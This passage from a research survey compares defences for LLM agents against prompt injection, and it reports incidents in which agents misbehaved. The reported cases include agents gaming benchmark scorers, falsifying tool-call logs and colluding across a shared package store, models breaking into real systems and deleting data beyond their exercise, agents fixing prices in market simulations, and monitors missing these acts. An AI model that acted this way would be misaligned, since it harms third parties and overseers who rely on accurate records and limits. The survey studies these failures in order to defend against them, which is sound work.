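Recorded runs can't settle whether a check on messages sees enough to judge them, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents find other unsafe routes after a direct violation fails. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a reviewer based on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reviewer prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was there, and a replay of the original runs would have missed those 22.

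A decisive test would run the same agents live on tasks where the experimenters have recorded in advance what the user wants. It would compare checks that receive progressively more information: the call alone, then the session's history, the origin of each value, the firm's own records, and finally everything the agent has read. The tasks would have to include actions outside the protocol and harm spread over several steps, and the attackers would have to adapt to each check. The experimenters would tune every check to block the same share of legitimate work, so that none could look better by refusing more.

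If a check with the history, origins and records missed about as few harmful actions as one with the agent's full input, middleware could have enough information, and the remaining task would be to supply it reliably. If it missed many more, the case for relying on the model's own judgement would be much stronger. Existing benchmarks can't support this comparison. Kekatos and colleagues found that the benchmarks they examined rarely record approvals and never record times, and they propose a twelve-field format that would make such histories usable.

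## Which placement stops more attacks, and at what cost?

Nobody has published a comparison of how many attacks each placement stops and at what cost, but several studies from 2026 tested more than one kind of defence in the same set-up. Their results conflict. In one study, training the model reduced attacks and rules outside it didn't, while in others outside rules stopped nearly every attack. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the agents could do and what the researchers counted as a successful attack.

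None of these studies tested a check written into the protocol itself. The best evidence for that placement is still the AttestMCP test. In that test, the strict setting blocked most cross-server attacks but also made agents fail more than a third of their tasks.

### A test that favoured the model

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server. They planted 56 attacks in the files, settings and program output that the agents would read. The attacks' goals included stealing login keys, creating administrator accounts and installing malicious software. Of the 41,824 attack runs, 26,220 had no defence, and in those the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time, averaged over 19 models.

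More capable models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its tasks under attack, but 26.3% of the attacks succeeded, often because it treated the planted instruction as a step the task required.

To compare defences, Nguyen and colleagues chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. They ran five models on this subset.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
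|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Hardened prompt | 14.3% |
| Labels around outside text | 25.7% |
| Outside text rewritten in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

The hardened prompt puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats the reminder after every command's output. With this prompt, completion of ordinary tasks rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, which screen chats for harmful content, missed most instructions hidden in files and program output. The comparison between the prompt and these classifiers is rough because four of the five models attempted only seven of the ten tasks with the prompt-based defences.

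Nguyen and colleagues also tested adapted versions of two of the rule-based systems described earlier: CaMeL, which controls where data may flow, and Progent, which limits each task to the tool calls it needs. The table gives the results under attack.

| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL-style | Attacks, Progent | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL-style | Tasks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
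| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success, and Progent prevented three of the models from finishing most of their work. The only statistically clear change in attack success was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is odd because a gate that only blocks actions shouldn't help attacks succeed. Sonnet's undefended rate may be artificially low. In the main test, a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its low score there as evidence of robustness.

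Meta SecAlign, which is trained to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions, was the only one of the three added defences to give a measurable gain. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report the trained models' task completion, but other tests suggest that the training does little harm to it. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the same training raised the larger model's task completion on AgentDojo from 53.7% to 67.0%. Completion rose from 33.7% to 41.7% on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, but fell from 66.5% to 62.7% on a web-browsing benchmark. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the training cut attack success against the 8-billion-parameter version from 27.1% to 1.4%. That version completed 25% of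 the tasks with or without the training, which is too few for a useful payment assistant.

The hardened prompt cut attack success by about three-quarters, the same proportion as SecAlign on the larger Llama model. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that a prompt can replace training. But both defences work by changing what the model decides to do, which matters for how INFUSE scored them.

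### Why the rules had little to work with

Every action in INFUSE was a shell command, a single line of text without the separate fields for supplier, amount and account that a rule can test in an MCP payment call. To adapt Progent, Nguyen and colleagues therefore had to break each command into the programs it ran and the places it could send or write data, then compare these with a list derived from the user's task.

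Many of the attacks would be hard to catch this way. One asked the agent to lower a version number in a project file, and another asked it to add a debugging option to a settings file. If the user's task involves editing the same files, a rule that permits the work will probably permit the attack too. The CaMeL adaptation left out CaMeL's interpreter and the separate model that reads untrusted text. It kept only a check on where commands could send or write data. Nguyen and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to these shell-level adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent. INFUSE didn't include a check like Tether, which inspects what a command did to the system instead of the command's text.

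A second problem is that the scoring can understate how many attacks CaMeL and Progent stop. Their results come from a model acting as judge, which counts an agent as compromised if its reasoning adopts the attacker's goal. If an agent decided to upload a login key and the gate blocked the command, the judge could still record a successful attack. The measure fully counts the attacks that training stops, because training prevents the agent from deciding to carry them out.

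Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the software around the model. They replayed 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in Claude Code and Codex, which offer structured tools. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Structured tools may explain part of the drop, but these products differ from the test agent in other ways, and some attacks might have failed on a second try anyway.

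### Rules with typed tools

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, avoided the scoring problem by recording what the model proposed separately from what happened. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks with 12 typed tools for uses such as email, files and industrial control settings. They tested each defence in 156 attack runs and 78 ordinary runs per model.

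| Defence | Attacks carried out, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Attacks carried out, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning, with outside text marked | 42% | 54% | 40% | 100% |
| Outside text marked, with a model as detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
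| Strict rules on arguments | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Permissions for the specific task | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Task permissions, marked text and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With task permissions in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of the attack runs, about as often as with no defence, but the rules let only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks through. A judge that counted every bad decision as a successful attack would have rated this defence nearly useless.

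The rules also helped the smaller model when there was no attacker. Without them, it made unauthorised calls in 40% of these runs. Blocking those calls raised the share of tasks it completed from 50% to 71%.

Fixed rules weren't always the best defence. On the 7-billion-parameter model, marking outside text and using the same model to look for injected instructions stopped every attack without losing any tasks. On the smaller model, that combination let 10% of attacks through, and the agent completed only 37% of ordinary tasks. A detector's value therefore depends heavily on the model, and an operator would have to measure it again each time the model changed.

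All 14 attacks that got past the task permissions came from one task, in which the agent put a false pressure reading in a report it was allowed to write. A false invoice in a real supplier's name would get past a rule about accounts in the same way.

The low rates are partly due to the study's design, because the permissions matched the list that Aljumaily and colleagues used to score the attacks. A real firm would have to write its permissions without that list, and the quality of its rules matters a great deal. Of 33 variants of harmful calls that would have worked, a list of permitted tools let through 27, simple argument checks 18, strict checks 6, and task permissions 1.

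Aljumaily and colleagues used only simulation to study human approval, the tracking of untrusted data, and attackers who adapt or fully control the model. When a compromised model kept asking for approval from a reviewer who had no rules to consult, severe harm occurred in every run. Automatically refusing requests after the first in each run reduced this to 17.3% of runs. Adding a reviewer to the task permissions cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale and required about 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task.

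These figures are probably too favourable to human review. The simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of violations, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. But the simulation underrates detectors, because it assumes that repeated attempts weaken them until every attack succeeds. That didn't happen with the real models, though they faced only fixed attacks.

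*NetInjectBench* (2026) also found that rules work better than prompts or reviewing models when tools are typed. It tested agents that manage computer networks. Against its stronger attacks, the unsafe-action rate was 37.8% with a safety prompt and 15.0% with a reviewing model. A list of permitted tools lowered the rate to 5.0%, but only by banning the main high-impact tool for everyone. With a policy gate, there were no unsafe actions in 240 runs, because the attacks lacked the authorisation record that the gate required. The result doesn't cover attacks that stay within what the user has authorised, such as the thief's payment.

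### Live accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent, with working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. The success rate ranged from 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded against every model. OpenClaw labeled messages from anyone in the group as the user's when it passed them to the model, so a stranger's request looked like an order from the owner. Instruction-hierarchy training can't correct this kind of false label.

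The researchers then added a filter that searches incoming text for known injection patterns, and fixed rules that allow each tool call, block it or hold it for human review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, attack success fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the rules held eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one, interrupting 1.0% of calls.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the policy to the benchmark's attacks, with seven custom rules for resources such as the wallet and the firewall, and that they tested the defence on only one model. They also counted a call held for review as stopped, which assumes that the person reviewing it would have refused it.

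The low rate of interruptions may not carry over to other work. Most ordinary tasks in the study didn't use the resources that the custom rules guarded, whereas an invoice assistant would use a guarded payment tool every day. The study also counts only the calls the defence interrupted and doesn't report how many tasks the agent finished.

### Limiting what the model reads

Middleware can also reduce attacks by controlling which tool descriptions reach the model. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, built a defence of this kind, Tool-Guard, against descriptions that steer how the agent uses other tools. They call the method isolated planning. Suppose a currency converter's description tells the invoice assistant to pay a fee to a stranger before converting anything. Tool-Guard would work as follows:

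1. The assistant reads all the tool descriptions and proposes the payment.
2. A reviewing model checks whether the payment fits the owner's request, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results. It never reads the tool descriptions, so the converter's text can't mislead it directly.
3. If the payment fails either test, Tool-Guard moves the payment tool into a separate group. It then asks the assistant to plan the next step twice, once with each group's descriptions. The payment tool stays available, but the assistant no longer reads the converter's description when deciding how to use it.

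On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero. When an automated attacker rewrote the descriptions to get around the defence, 2.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15.5% without Tool-Guard.

In a further test with GPT-4o, Tool-Guard's checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but the agent completed only 55.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 72.2% when Tool-Guard also separated the tools. Separating the tools therefore mainly helps the agent complete its ordinary tasks.

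Compared with an undefended agent, Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and took 3.7 times as long. Progent took only 1.2 times as long but used more than three times as many tokens. Attacks succeeded much more often against Progent than against Tool-Guard, but the researchers had written some of the poisoned descriptions specifically to mislead the model that drafts Progent's policies. Tool-Guard wouldn't stop the invoice thief, because the thief's account number appears in an email and the second test accepts values from tool results.

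Some ordinary gateways have a similar effect without checking anything. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways in their default settings. Four show the model every available tool at once, while the other three make it search for the tools it needs. The table gives averages for each type, with attacks planted in tools or in the data they return.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks, all tools shown | Attacks, all tools shown | Ordinary tasks, search | Attacks, search |
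|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's agent kit | 75.3% | 60.5% | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's agent kit | 87.2% | 47.2% | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | 86.7% | 42.5% | 71.8% | 15.6% |

The large drop in attacks in the first row is misleading because GPT-5.1 often failed to search for tools correctly, so it failed at the attacker's tasks as well as the user's. With one gateway, it completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks, which Zheng and colleagues call "capability collapse". The GPT-5.4 results are more informative because searching cut attack success by about a third but task completion by only two percentage points.

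Almost all of that gain came from stopping attacks hidden in tools. Attacks in returned data, such as the thief's email, succeeded about equally often with both types of gateway. The search gateways also differed greatly from one another. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost, which shortens tool descriptions, and 41% with Enkrypt.

The time and tokens used depend on how many tools are connected. With only the tools for the task, GPT-5.4 averaged 30.1 seconds per task when it had to search for tools and 20.8 seconds when it was shown all the tools. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, it averaged 38.7 seconds with search and 64.1 without, and each turn used about 12,600 tokens with search and 233,300 without. These results all come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

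### Why the numbers disagree

A benchmark's wording can change the result even when the attack and the model stay the same. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports 28,904 trials on three benchmarks that changed only what the agent read, mostly tool names, and kept the task, the harmful action and the scoring fixed.

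Many malicious tools in Agent Security Bench have threatening names. Replacing these with neutral ones, such as "DNSPoisoning" with "DNSConfiguration", raised attack success from 36.7% to 48.3% on GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In MCPTox, where most names are neutral, switching to threatening names lowered attack success from 32.0% to 21.0% on GPT-5-mini and from 9.0% to 4.9% on Haiku. Neutral names with the same length and style as the threatening ones produced 8.5 points of the 11-point fall on GPT-5-mini, so the threat itself explains only part of the effect.

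Threatening tool names had less effect on attacks in AgentDojo, changing their success rate by only half a percentage point. But agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks that needed the renamed tool fell by 5.4 points.

A ten-point gap between defences tested on different benchmarks may therefore come from wording alone. Alarming tool names could also favour some placements over others. A trained model or a reviewing model may react to the name "DNSPoisoning", but a rule that compares account numbers returns the same result whatever the payment tool is called.

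Studies also count successful attacks differently. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses in words. Karamchandani and colleagues found such refusals in 5–28% of the successes the benchmark recorded. INFUSE's judge can instead undercount successes. In a sample weighted towards disputed cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people agreed that the agent had obeyed the attacker.

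The results also depend on the model and the tasks. INFUSE's hardened prompt worked well, but the two prompting methods tested in *AgentDyn* only slightly reduced attack success. In *NetInjectBench*, prompts protected Llama 3.1 8B much better than Qwen2.5 7B. *AgentDyn* also tested a filter that chooses the permitted tools at the start of a task. The filter preserved most of the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo, but it blocked too much legitimate work on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks.

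Most of these tests used fixed attacks, and defences that did well against those have often failed against attackers who adapt. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested.

Fixed rules may hold up better, though the evidence is thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one weak attack on one weak model, and LaunchSafe, the company behind it, builds security tools on the same principle. In *Only What You've Signed up For*, a policy fixed before the agent read any outside text blocked every adaptive attack. When a language model chose the policy, attackers succeeded in about 10%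 of the banking scenarios.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the defences fairly, researchers would need to test the same models with each defence on both typed tools and a command line. INFUSE's results are weak evidence about a gateway that inspects payment calls, as are the typed-tool results about a coding agent that writes its own scripts. Researchers would also record separately whether the model attempted a harmful action, whether the action took effect and how much damage it did. They could then measure how well training prevents bad decisions and how well outside rules stop those decisions from taking effect.

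The people who write the rules shouldn't know the attacks or the answers used for scoring. LivePI, the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, and Liu's tests of execution controls didn't meet this standard. Attackers would need to be given the same time and information against every defence, and the researchers would repeat each test with several sets of tool names.

Evaluations should measure each defence's drawbacks as carefully as its security. They should report how many tasks are completed with and without an attack, the delay, the computing power used and how often the defence interrupts a person. Real people should make the approval decisions in these tests, because a simulated reviewer that catches 90% of violations can make a weak system look safe.

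Researchers should also test combinations of defences, because their drawbacks can add up. In the study by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding marked text and a detector to the task permissions removed the last successful attacks on both models. The larger model still completed all its ordinary tasks, but the smaller one's completion rate fell from 71% to 44%.

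## What if the agent itself is the source of harm?

Nearly all the tests compared so far involve an outsider attacking a well-meaning agent. No attacker is involved when the assistant splits an invoice to avoid a second signature, and some defences don't work in that case. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user's request and the plan a model makes from it, and restrict data from outside. If the planning model itself splits the invoice, the supplier's account is genuine, the data labels are correct and both payments go through. Written limits work better here, because a cap on the total paid to each supplier applies whatever the agent's motive.

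A limit still has to cover the route the agent takes. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems by routes their developers hadn't planned for.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that they could see what other agents were doing through a shared store of software packages, and began using it to post messages to each other.

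In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark scored answers. They could already produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

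The agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. They reasoned that the attack would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

A check built into A2A would not have inspected these messages, because the agents didn't use A2A. A gateway could have recorded the traffic to the package store, but the agents had permission to use the store, and someone would have had to anticipate that they could use it to talk to each other. The invoice assistant could similarly send messages through a shared folder or the reference field of a payment.

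The agents also falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which the log showed one tool call but the agent had run another. These were small tests, intended to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and the preparations left visible traces. But the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

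Some rules, such as a cap on total payments or a ban on certain combinations of tools, depend on the agent's earlier actions. If the agent can alter the record of those actions, it can make such a rule return the wrong answer. The payment server's own list of transfers would be harder for the agent to falsify than a log on the computer where the agent runs.

### Agents that explained away the evidence

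The four incidents Anthropic assessed in September 2026 involved agents working alone. In exercises built by an outside company, Claude models had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.
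- An internal research model lost its target when the test shut the machine down. It went looking for the target on the internet and broke into an unrelated system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command for doing so didn't work, and the model went on to break into an outsider's machine.

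Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but was about as likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route.

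Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it kept interacting with the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice in the company's own output that access was prohibited lowered this to 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was limited to reading. A note from the operator lowered it to zero. This gives some support to putting labels in a protocol, since a plain statement about permission, delivered with a tool's output, changed the model's behavior. But a label works only if the model heeds it, and Mythos 5 explained away everything short of an explicit statement.

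Instructions also became less effective within a few steps. Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task shortly before Mythos 5's harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, 55% of the time when one more step followed it, and 40% when three did. A firm that forbids split invoices at the start of a long job therefore can't rely on the assistant to follow that rule when it makes the payments. Middleware can repeat the reminder before each payment or, more reliably, enforce the rule itself.

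Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation works whatever the model believes, which is a strong argument for outside controls. But the people running these tests thought the isolation was already in place. Isolation is also impossible when the task requires a connection, as with an invoice assistant that needs access to email and payments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

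### Why training failed, and whether it can improve

Anthropic's training didn't prevent the break-ins, and its tests before release didn't reveal how badly the models could behave. Part of the reason was that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees found much more usable. The other version had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left this practice out of the released version.

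A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a partly trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of such exercises. The model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored 4.1.

Newer models also do better, but not well enough to rely on their judgement alone. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

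Better security doesn't remove the need for better training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect stronger security controls alone to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable.

### What the monitors would have caught

Anthropic also tested whether two of its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One monitor was the reviewing model from Claude Code's auto mode. The other was an offline monitor, which reads records afterwards and flags suspicious behaviour.

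| Incident | Actions the auto-mode reviewer would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Offline monitor without the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | about 1% | about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | about 50% during the attack | not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | flagged the incident, share not reported | none |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's own messages from the auto-mode reviewer. With the internal research model, however, the monitor probably caught the incident only because the model eventually recognised a real company and wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by always including the reasoning or always removing it. They could run one monitor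 with the reasoning and another without it, but this would produce more false alarms.

The auto-mode reviewer's low score on the internal research model may come from its instructions, which tell it not to block ordinary security exercises. A reviewer for payments could have a similar weakness if its instructions described paying suppliers as routine. In a small number of replays, even when the reviewer blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one, which the reviewer usually blocked again.

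Filters that detect hacking react to the exercise's instructions, so they would have stopped all three incidents almost immediately. Anthropic had left them off because they would also have stopped the legitimate part of the test. Its newer monitors, designed to block sandbox escapes as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour on replay. This is encouraging, but these were known incidents, and future ones may look different.

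### Collusion in simulated markets

An agent can also contribute to harm when none of its actions looks wrong on its own. Suppose two of the firm's suppliers use agents to decide what to sell. If each agent learns to leave one product to the other supplier, both suppliers can charge more. Every quote the assistant receives would be genuine and correctly formed, so there would be no reason for a gateway at the firm to refuse it.

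*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written ban or outside enforcement prevents this. Two agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products over many rounds. In each round, each agent chose how much of each product to make. Each product's price was P = α − Q/β, where Q is the firms' total output of it, α is the price at which demand disappears, and β determines how quickly the price falls as output grows. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could read the market's history and keep notes.

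The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of these six pairings played 15 times under each of three conditions:

- With no rules, the agents simply sought profit.
- With a written ban, each agent's prompt contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and the division of markets.
- With outside enforcement, a program without a language model looked for signs of collusion in the public results. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and in the last resort suspended a firm for a few rounds. Firms that returned to competing could recover their standing.

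The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by measuring how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with what the firms would do if they were competing.

| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
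| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered it for two Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 games per pairing, some of these changes may be due to chance. The agents received the ban again in every round, so the kind of fading that Anthropic found with Mythos 5 probably doesn't explain the ban's failure.

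The program took action in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines, so most agents moved away from collusion only after it had warned or penalised them.

The experiment also favours enforcement in two ways. First, the program looked for specialisation and dominance, the same signs the researchers used to score collusion, so an agent could have learned to avoid them while still keeping prices high. Profits did fall by about 16%, but fines account for part of that. Second, agents under enforcement received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover. Agents under a general ban received no such feedback, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from clearer information.

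The result also isn't evidence against training, because the written ban was only text in a prompt. The researchers distinguish the ban from Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. A trained aversion to price-fixing might work better, though Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

### Is alignment a property of the interaction?

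Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that alignment in a group depends on the system around the agents as well as on each model. In their view, a designer needn't give every agent good values if the rules make good behaviour the most profitable choice. They state the condition as pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for a round, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 a round and is penalised a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least $400.

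*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) extends the idea to agents that meet across the internet with no central operator. It lists 64 functions that human institutions perform, such as settling disputes, enforcing membership rules and passing on values, and looks for them in the network of agents built on OpenClaw. At most 19% were present. A review of MCP, A2A and other agent protocols also found technical infrastructure with little governance. The paper identifies what is missing according to one sociological theory, but doesn't test whether adding it would make agents behave better.

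The OpenAI incident supports part of this view. Together, the agents achieved things they probably couldn't have achieved alone, and testing one agent in isolation would not have revealed how readily hundreds would join an attack. But the incident also provides the best objection. Enforcement depends on accurate evidence, and agents that can falsify the record can reduce p, perhaps to almost nothing. It also depends on each agent caring about its own penalty, and some of OpenAI's agents were willing to fail their own tasks to help the group. Ruan concedes that hostile agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and argues that enforcement has to be designed for such agents from the start.

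Training also changes how agents respond to the same surroundings. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, with a message board where other agents had left notes about the attack. None of the eight released Anthropic models in the test carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. The test may understate the effect of the group, because a board with notes is much simpler than hundreds of agents urging one another on. Still, both the test and Anthropic's own incidents, in which each agent worked alone, show that interaction between agents isn't the whole explanation.

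### How much confidence independent evaluators have

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, based on claims about what the models can do in secret, how well training has worked and what the safeguards would stop. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment likely to be mitigated, but considers mitigation only somewhat likely for a hidden flaw that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

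METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess is also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had proved reliable. They think the report's evidence is far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubt that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

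The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reassurance came mostly from what the models couldn't yet do, so it will weaken as they improve, which is uncomfortable for people who rely on training or monitoring. The conclusion concerns catastrophic harm, however. A small firm faces lesser risks from an agent that oversteps, and can limit many of them by capping payments.

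### Evidence that would settle the question

Simulations alone can't settle the question. If a model correctly treats a simulation as unreal, its behaviour there may be weak evidence of what it would do with a real bank account. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment test, outsiders often can't tell whether training improved its behaviour or only taught it to pass.

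Records from real use would help. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Companies should also record how much activity they searched, so that others can estimate how common the behaviour is. The search method also matters. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents and nothing else as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts.

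Researchers could then run experiments with no attacker, using both ordinary models and models trained to misbehave. They would give the agents tasks that tempt them to break a limit, and vary whether the agents work alone or in groups. In each case, they would test the same limit in four forms: an instruction in the prompt, a trained disposition, a fixed rule and an instruction to a reviewing model. The agents would also need access to channels that the checks don't cover. The researchers would measure harm separately from the signs that trigger enforcement.

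If the deliberately misbehaving agents still caused little harm under fixed rules, that would be strong evidence for relying on middleware, at least for the kinds of action the rules cover. If they regularly found other ways to cause harm while well-trained agents stayed within the limit, developers would have to rely more on training. To test the claim about interaction, researchers would check whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a group, and whether changing the group's rules restores good behaviour without retraining any of them.

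## Who writes the policy, and who must enforce it?

A limit on payments works only if someone writes it and a program enforces it. In the invoice example, the owner knows which suppliers are genuine but probably can't program a gateway. The companies that provide the model, the host and the payment server can write the software but don't know the firm's suppliers. Each company controls only one part of the path and may assume another will do the checking.

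### Assigning each attack to a defender

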